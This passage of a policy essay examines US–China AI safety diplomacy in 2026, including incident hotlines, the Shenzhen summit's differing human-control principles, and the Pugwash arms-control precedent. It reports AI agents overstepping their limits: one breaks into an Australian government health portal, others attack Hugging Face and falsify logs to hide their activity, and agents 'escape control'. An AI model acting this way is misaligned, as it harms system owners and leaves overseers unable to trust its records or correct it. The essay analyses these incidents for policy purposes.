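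A case in Australia shows why Triolo puts domestic reporting first. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into a government health portal. According to CCTV News, OpenAI noticed only when it reviewed its records in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. If this had happened between the United States and China, even a perfect communication line between the two capitals would have gone unused for nearly three months, because nobody in Washington would have known there was anything to report.

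The call would also have to be credible. Suppose a cyberattack from computers in China hits American power companies, and officials in Washington think it equally likely that Beijing ordered it or that an AI agent acted alone. Beijing calls to say it was an accident. If China would make such a call after every real accident and after half of its deliberate attacks, the call raises the probability of an accident from 50% to only 67%. If China also sends evidence that it could fake for only one deliberate attack in 20, the probability rises to 95%.

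The most useful evidence would probably be the agent's own records, but sharing them could show a rival how the system works, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The records may also be wrong. VOA notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a government could send false evidence without knowing it. Fearon's theory explains why a state might lie about an attack, but an official who relied on it alone wouldn't think to ask whether the AI had falsified its records. The staff who answer the calls will need to understand both how states behave and how AI agents behave.

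Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command. The American and Chinese armed forces might hear about it through a separate channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In the first hours nobody may know whether a failure is an AI accident or an act of war, so the people using the leaders' channel and the military channel would also need to talk to each other.

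### Shenzhen and the meaning of human control

Bessent had described ambitious plans for November. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to agree on the main AI risks, including agents that escape control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, he also said he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. AI safety researchers have asked for this kind of technical exchange.

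The leaders met on 19 November and produced several versions of what they had agreed.

| Speaker | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Bessent, November 2026 | The launch of any major military operation |
| Xi, November 2026 | AI itself, always |

Bessent's version covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is the least settled. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying, in one sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A navy that lets a computer shoot down incoming missiles would break the first rule but might comply with the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that neither rule appeared in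 any written statement after the talks.

Xi's sentence is closest to what worries AI safety researchers, since an AI system can escape control without any military operation. The Hugging Face attack would violate his principle but not Bessent's. Xi's sentence is also the hardest to apply, because almost every developer would say that its systems are under human control, and most would believe it until an accident happened.

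Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". This was a clear change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails in case the United States lost its lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. The same article reports growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Trump's remark that the technology might be "too super" suggests that he had become somewhat concerned about the danger. But nothing he said shows that an argument from AI safety research changed his view, so this probably does not qualify as the fourth grade of engagement.

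When a reporter in Shenzhen asked what a minimum level of safeguards would involve, Trump answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Liu Chong, a Chinese security analyst, had proposed that the two countries begin by agreeing on shared terms for AI risks. A treaty or a hotline would depend on such terms. If Washington reports every "loss of control" and Beijing uses the phrase only for a system that nobody can switch off, a long silence from Beijing will look like concealment. Trump's order to call all AI "super intelligence" makes it harder to agree on terms.

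Shared terms would help foreign-policy experts and AI researchers as well as the two countries. A short list of defined incidents, each with an example, would have made the answers about loss of control in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey easier to interpret, and diplomats could use the same list.

The next round of the official dialogue was a separate meeting from the summit. UDN reports that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November and had discussed its agenda and participants in several rounds of preparation. This is a single outlet's advance report, so whether the officials met remains unconfirmed. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic aim for such a meeting was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

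### What passed from unofficial to official talks

Several official positions resemble earlier proposals by scientists and strategists. Two years before Trump and Xi agreed to report severe incidents, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for authorities to detect them. Bessent has shown interest in agents that escape control and in testing before release, both common concerns among AI safety researchers.

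Other explanations are at least as good. Governments have used hotlines since 1963, and a diplomat who read about Hugging Face in the newspaper could have thought of one without a scientist's help. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in CCTV's programme that people had discussed a kind of "red phone" for AI, so companies were promoting the idea too. Agents repeatedly escaped control that year, which would easily explain Bessent's worry about them.

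The two statements on human control have older sources. In 2022, before the scientists' dialogues began, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Chinese ethical guidelines from 2021 said that AI should always remain under human control, in almost the same words that Xi later used in Shenzhen. The Brookings dialogue is old enough to have influenced either text. Its participants may have helped by showing each government that the other would accept such a promise, but only their notes or officials' memoirs could confirm that.

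Unofficial talks may have done more to maintain contacts than to supply wording. When the official talks lapsed after 2024, Edelman's dialogue continued, and the scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025. The officials who restarted the talks in 2026 could therefore call on people in both countries who knew what had offended the other side last time.

### The Cold War precedent

Supporters of these dialogues often compare them with the scientists' meetings that helped bring about nuclear arms control. The best known are the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957.

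Emanuel Adler supplied the theory behind the comparison in a 1992 article on how the idea of arms control developed. He described the American strategists and scientists who worked it out as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, and what policy should achieve. They met at universities and at RAND in the late 1950s, and several joined the Kennedy administration. Their ideas also reached Soviet experts, partly through the Pugwash conferences.

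The hardest idea to pass on was that missile defence, which seems purely defensive, can make striking first more attractive, because it works best against the few missiles a rival has left after a first strike. The rival will also build more missiles to overcome it. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann put this argument to a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, and the Soviet participants disliked it. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it in 1967 when the American defence secretary explained it to him. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each of them to two missile defence sites.

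If Adler is right that the argument helped to persuade Soviet leaders, it reached the fourth grade of engagement on the scale used for AI, after eight years of repetition. Soviet leaders also had reasons unrelated to Pugwash. Missile defence was extremely expensive, and they feared that the Americans would be better at it.

CSET and GovAI resemble the American half of Adler's account. They brought together people from separate fields, some of whom entered government with a shared view of why chips mattered. Like the missile defence argument, the AI safety community's claim that a country can harm itself by winning the race sounds wrong to most officials at first. So far neither government has accepted it.

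The comparison fails in important ways. The arms controllers disagreed about a great deal, but nobody doubted that a hydrogen bomb would destroy a city, because both countries had tested one. AI experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon and whether it would resist its makers. By Adler's definition they are not yet one epistemic community, because they don't share beliefs about what causes the danger, and the foreign-policy experts who ought to belong to that community share even fewer of these beliefs.

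In CCTV's programme, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, draws a simpler parallel. He says the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate in the 1950s to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and today no country wants AI to take over. His account of the common interest is convincing, but leaders who had shared that interest all along acted on it only after the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war. The first hotline dates from 1963, according to the same programme, and the main treaties came later still.

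Cold War leaders knew which decision would cause the disaster they feared, and that they would make it themselves. A leader today can sincerely want to prevent an AI takeover and still speed up his country's AI research, because he doesn't believe his own country's laboratories could cause one. The hotline to Moscow helped Kennedy's successors because it connected them to the person who commanded the Soviet missiles. A leader who used a similar channel during an AI crisis might reach someone who had to ask a company what its system had done.

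The experts are also less independent than the physicists at Pugwash, many of whom had worked on weapons but didn't own them or sell access to them. A large share of the people who best understand advanced AI now work for the companies that build it, and governments need their knowledge to judge any agreement. Lehane's "red phone" may be a very good idea, but he represents the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal.
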